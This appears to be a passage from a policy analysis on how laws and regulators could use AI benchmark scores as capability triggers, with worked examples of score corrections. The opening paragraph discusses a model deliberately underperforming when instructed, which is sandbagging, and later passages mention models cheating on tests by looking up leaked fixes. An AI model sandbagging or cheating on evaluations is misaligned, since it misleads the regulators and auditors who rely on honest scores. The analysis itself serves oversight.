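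That experiment shows what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI found that it was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. The result still matters for threshold decisions, because deliberate underperformance can make a model seem to be below a threshold it has crossed, which is the most harmful kind of error. A company that wants to use a low score as evidence of safety should first instruct the model to hide its ability and measure how often its auditors notice. If they usually miss it, the company should give the low score little weight and look for evidence that the model cannot easily suppress, such as the results of further training on the same kind of task.

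## What laws and regulators should do

The EU, California, New York and Illinois all have laws on the most advanced AI models, but none of these laws automatically imposes a duty when a model reaches a certain benchmark score. Whether a law applies usually depends on how much computation the developer used to train the model and, in the three states, also on the developer's revenue. Scores serve mainly as evidence about models the law already covers.

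| Law | What triggers the main duties | Where a benchmark score matters |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training with more than 10^25 operations, or a decision by the European Commission | Evidence for or against classification, and required evaluations |
| California SB 53 | Training with more than 10^26 operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million | The developer's own thresholds and published results |
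| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California, with a yearly outside audit from 2028 |

### Where scores enter the law

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models. Its provider has extra duties to test the model and reduce its risks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A provider that disagrees has to prove otherwise, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

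The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The criteria in the EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* include benchmarks and evaluations as well as the model's size, training data and computation, as Vanschoren notes in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025). A high score could help to bring a smaller model under the Act, and a low one could help a provider argue that its model should not be covered. The Commission can revise the compute threshold or add benchmarks through secondary legislation, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. Under the EU AI Act's *Recital 111*, any such benchmark should be a strong predictor of a model's capabilities and risks. An unaudited score on public coding tasks would be unlikely to meet that standard, since leaked fixes have accounted for up to 28% of the reported score.

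Providers of these models can follow the voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or tell the Commission how else they will comply. To prevent under-elicitation, the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do, and to match the abilities of people who might misuse it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Signatories must also hire qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is already proven comparably safe or they cannot find any after reasonable efforts, according to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 (EUbusiness, *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*).

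The three state laws share most of their wording: AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its own capability thresholds. With each new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, but it chooses which benchmarks to use.

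A score can still have legal force in these states. In New York and Illinois, a developer that breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. If the framework promised stronger safeguards once a model scored 70% on a named benchmark, the company would have to add them at that score or risk the fine. This gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague, and vague thresholds are harder for outsiders to check.

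The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. So a company that honestly reports a score has probably broken no rule, even if an auditor later corrects it. A misleadingly low hacking score offered as evidence that a model is safe would clearly count as a statement about catastrophic risk, but an inflated coding score in an advertisement may not.

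### Why lawmakers chose compute and revenue

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but nobody can measure its benchmark scores until the model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* argues that computation is currently the best way to pick out models for closer scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, and outsiders can verify it. In the EU, a provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose notification even earlier, when the company commits the resources.

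Under California's law, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training or release, and that outsiders can verify. Benchmark scores meet all three criteria poorly. The revenue test has a different aim, which the legislature described as avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier.

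Training computation doesn't reflect improvements made after training. When AISI gave the best models a larger token budget, its estimate of their time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 2 hours to 14, though their training computation had not changed. Computation also misses some small models that learned from large ones, a technique called distillation. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computation, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, but the final text has no separate rule for them. For distilled models, the EU's guidelines also count the original model's computation, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

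The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year, so a new company with a very capable model and few sales would avoid the heaviest duties. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law. A federal framework that Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would partly close this gap. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development.

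### Proposals for capability-based triggers

In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) developed a score-based test for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They propose using six benchmarks, including 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. To weight the scores, they use principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination that best captures the differences between models. Using four of the benchmarks and more than 30 models, they got weights of 3.27 for GPQA-diamond, 2.60 for MMLU-Pro and 2.30 for MATH-level-5, which are all sets of difficult questions, and 1.98 for HumanEval, a programming test.

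To get a model's combined score, the regulator would multiply each of its four results, as a fraction between 0 and 1, by that result's weight, add the products and subtract 5.25. The average model in the sample scores zero. A model has high-impact capabilities if it scores at least as high as a reference model that the regulator chooses. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

Contamination could easily determine the result of such a test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base scored 100% on HumanEval but 3.66% once researchers gave it no credit for leaked problems. That difference equals 1.9 on the combined scale, about twice GPT-4o's lead over the average model. Giving no credit for leaked problems overcorrects, but even a quarter of the reduction would equal about half that lead.

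Comparing models' scores with a reference score helps if both are inflated equally, because the inflation cancels out. But in Jain's reruns on SWE-bench Multilingual, access to published fixes added 0.3 points to Claude Opus 4.6's score and 9.1 points to Opus 4.8's. The SWE-bench sample is also small. Single-attempt scores on all 500 tasks vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs, and on 50 similar tasks they would vary about three times as much, or by 7 to 19 points.

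To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues would exempt a model from further testing if it does badly on a cheap test, which in their illustration means scoring below 65% on MMLU-Pro. A developer could then avoid the duties just by making its model do badly on one benchmark. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend revising the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, which is sensible but may still be too slow, since OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro after five months.

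Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks, which test directly for harmful behaviour, because a model with modest general ability might still help someone carry out an attack. But these benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the risks. Vanschoren also warns that a test that is too broad could burden smaller companies and one that is too narrow could leave serious dangers unaddressed.

For now, lawmakers should use capability scores to supplement compute thresholds. The law would cover any model that exceeded either a compute threshold or a capability threshold. Large models would then stay covered even if they scored low, and a high score could bring in a small model below the compute threshold.

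### When a low score pays

A developer selling a model wants a high benchmark score, but if high scores bring audits and delays, it wants a low one. Hobbhahn and colleagues say the developer could get a low score by training the model to do worse on the benchmark or by testing a capable model badly. They expect concern for reputation to discourage both, because a low score makes the product look weak.

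That deterrent works only if customers and regulators see the same number. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on CORE-Bench in one harness and 78% in another, before any regrading. A developer facing a 60% trigger could advertise the higher score and submit the lower one. To prevent this, a regulator could count the highest score the developer has published anywhere for the model. The developer could then get below the trigger only by publicly correcting its marketing. It might respond by publishing no score, so the regulator also needs the power to run the test.

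Developers can also manipulate corrections. A developer whose score has crossed a trigger has good reason to look for false passes, since correcting them lowers the score, and little reason to look for false fails. On SWE-bench Verified, correcting only the false passes caused by weak tests would take about 15 points off the leading submissions' average, but correcting both kinds of error would take off only 3 to 8. A regulator should therefore reject any correction based on a review of the passes alone. It should also be able to order a correction that raises the score.

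### Designing a trigger that can be corrected

The least risky use of a score is to open an inquiry. When a model reaches the trigger, the regulator would ask for records and consider other evidence before imposing the full duties. If the score was mistaken, the company would lose some staff time but would not have to maintain unnecessary safeguards for months. But an inquiry requires a capable regulator. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this criticism of a proposed federal evaluation requirement. CAISI would have to test models before release but could not block them, and developers could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend on CAISI's staffing.

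The rule also has to name the benchmark version and the harness. Otherwise, a model such as Opus 4.8 could be above the trigger in one harness and below it in another. Hobbhahn and colleagues specify the prompting method and number of runs for question-and-answer tests, and a basic set of tools for agents. Their procedure doesn't limit access to the web or version history, and that access produced much of the inflation in coding scores. A regulator should add those limits, set the token budget, and specify how to count runs in which the model cheated. It should keep these details in a schedule it can update, because a legislature would take too long to replace a faulty benchmark. Part of the test should be secret, because developers can train for a public test once the rule names it.

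Developers should have to keep the full transcripts, the submitted work and the grader's output for any score near a trigger. Storage is cheap, and without these records nobody can tell how the model passed. The EU Code provides a model for how long to keep them, since its signatories must keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Transcripts of hacking tests may contain working attacks, so inspectors should read those transcripts on the company's premises.

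Independent reruns give better evidence than transcripts alone, but they cost more. The evaluator should run the model once with the leaks closed and once with a larger token budget, since leaks can inflate a score and a small budget can lower it. Regulators can reserve reruns for scores near the trigger. A model that scores 95% against a 60% trigger would remain above it even after a 28% cut, the largest in Jain's reruns.

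During the checks, the model could have provisional status, with a deadline for corrections. Its developer would keep records, report incidents and give evaluators access, but would not yet have the full duties. Sixty days should be enough for a rerun, since METR needs at least one or two weeks for a typical evaluation. If the developer delays the checks, the provisional duties should continue so that it gains nothing by waiting. If the regulator is late, it should have to justify each extension publicly.

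A model should also have to score lower to leave the regime than to enter it. With a single threshold of 70%, a model near it could move in and out by chance, and a developer could repeat the test until it got a low enough score. An exit threshold of 65% would make this tactic much less useful. But two equally capable models could then have different duties, which is unfair to the developer whose model entered first. The regulator should limit this difference by deciding again after six months, based on more than the score.

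Developers should have to publish corrections to benchmark scores within, say, 30 days of confirming an error, whether the score rises or falls. Each notice should give the old and new scores, the reason for the change and the results for each task. The state laws let developers amend reports of safety incidents but have no equivalent rule for scores. New York may not need another statute, because its new AI office can already consider additional publication requirements. Any such rule should protect developers that correct honest mistakes, so that it doesn't discourage them from looking for errors.

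### An example with a 70% trigger

Suppose a law opens an inquiry at 70% on a benchmark of 500 tasks and sets the exit level at 65%. A developer announces a score of 72%, so its model receives provisional status. An outside evaluator reads the transcripts and finds that the model looked up a published fix in 60 of its 360 passes. The evaluator reruns those 60 tasks without access to the fixes, and the model passes 40 of them. The evaluator then checks the failures and finds five correct solutions that the grader had rejected.

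| Calculation | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's announcement | 360 | 72% |
| Delete every pass with a lookup | 300 | 60% |
| Rerun those tasks without the fixes | 340 | 68% |
| Also accept the five correct solutions | 345 | 69% |

The developer would prefer the 60% figure, which would end the inquiry, but that figure overcorrects by removing every pass that involved a lookup. The corrected score is 69%, which is below the trigger but above the exit level. The developer publishes the correction, and the provisional duties continue while the regulator considers other evidence. If a larger token budget then let the model solve ten more tasks, its score would rise to 71%. With a single threshold of 70%, the duties would have stopped and started again within weeks.

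If the corrected score had been 62%, the inquiry would have ended. The developer would have had to keep records and cooperate for up to 60 days because of the mistake.

### Who could do the checking

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a shift from developers' own reports to independent verification. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

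The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which may not require rerunning any benchmark. A developer could follow its framework perfectly while relying on a wrong score. But the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has grounds to check the scores behind a safety claim. The Illinois act lets developers restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard to review thousands of transcripts. The developer also chooses the auditor, who may want to be hired again.

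Government institutes do not depend on developers for fees, and both AISI and CAISI have already found cheating in transcripts. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that because there are only about five leading developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a new private industry. The institutes would still need enough staff to keep up with every major release.

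Evaluators who work inside the companies have the best access. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire that set the scope of each group's work. These groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

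Those limits matter when a score has legal consequences. Anthropic's redactions have already kept outsiders from checking METR's assessment of faster AI research. A delay in publication could also outlast a 60-day correction period. The law should let evaluators give regulators an unredacted report immediately, even if the public version comes later. It should also guarantee evaluators' access, which now depends on agreements with the companies.

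### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was unclear how best to test for the most serious risks, so early legislation could easily have been ineffective. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted Congress to require independent testing and let the government block dangerous releases. Under its proposal, a government agency would review at least once a year which developers the rules cover. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further and proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

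The wait would leave time for reruns, though probably not for a full audit of a benchmark. But someone would have to decide what counts as "much stronger", and developers would benefit from making each improvement look small. They could test the new model badly or leave an inflated score for the old one uncorrected. Regulators would therefore need to test both models in the same harness, with the same leaks closed and enough compute for each.

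David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", the term for companies shaping regulation to serve their own interests, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established developers could afford extra testing more easily than a new rival. A high revenue or spending threshold reduces that problem, but a trigger based on capability alone would bring it back, because a small company could reach it.

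The objection applies especially to the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI produced both agent benchmarks in the Joint Research Centre's proposed basket, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-Bench. A developer that helps to choose the official test could favour one on which its models score well, to help its marketing, or one on which they score badly, once high scores bring duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that an expert group could oversee the selection. Its members should have no financial stake in any developer, and they should publish their reasons for adding or dropping a benchmark.
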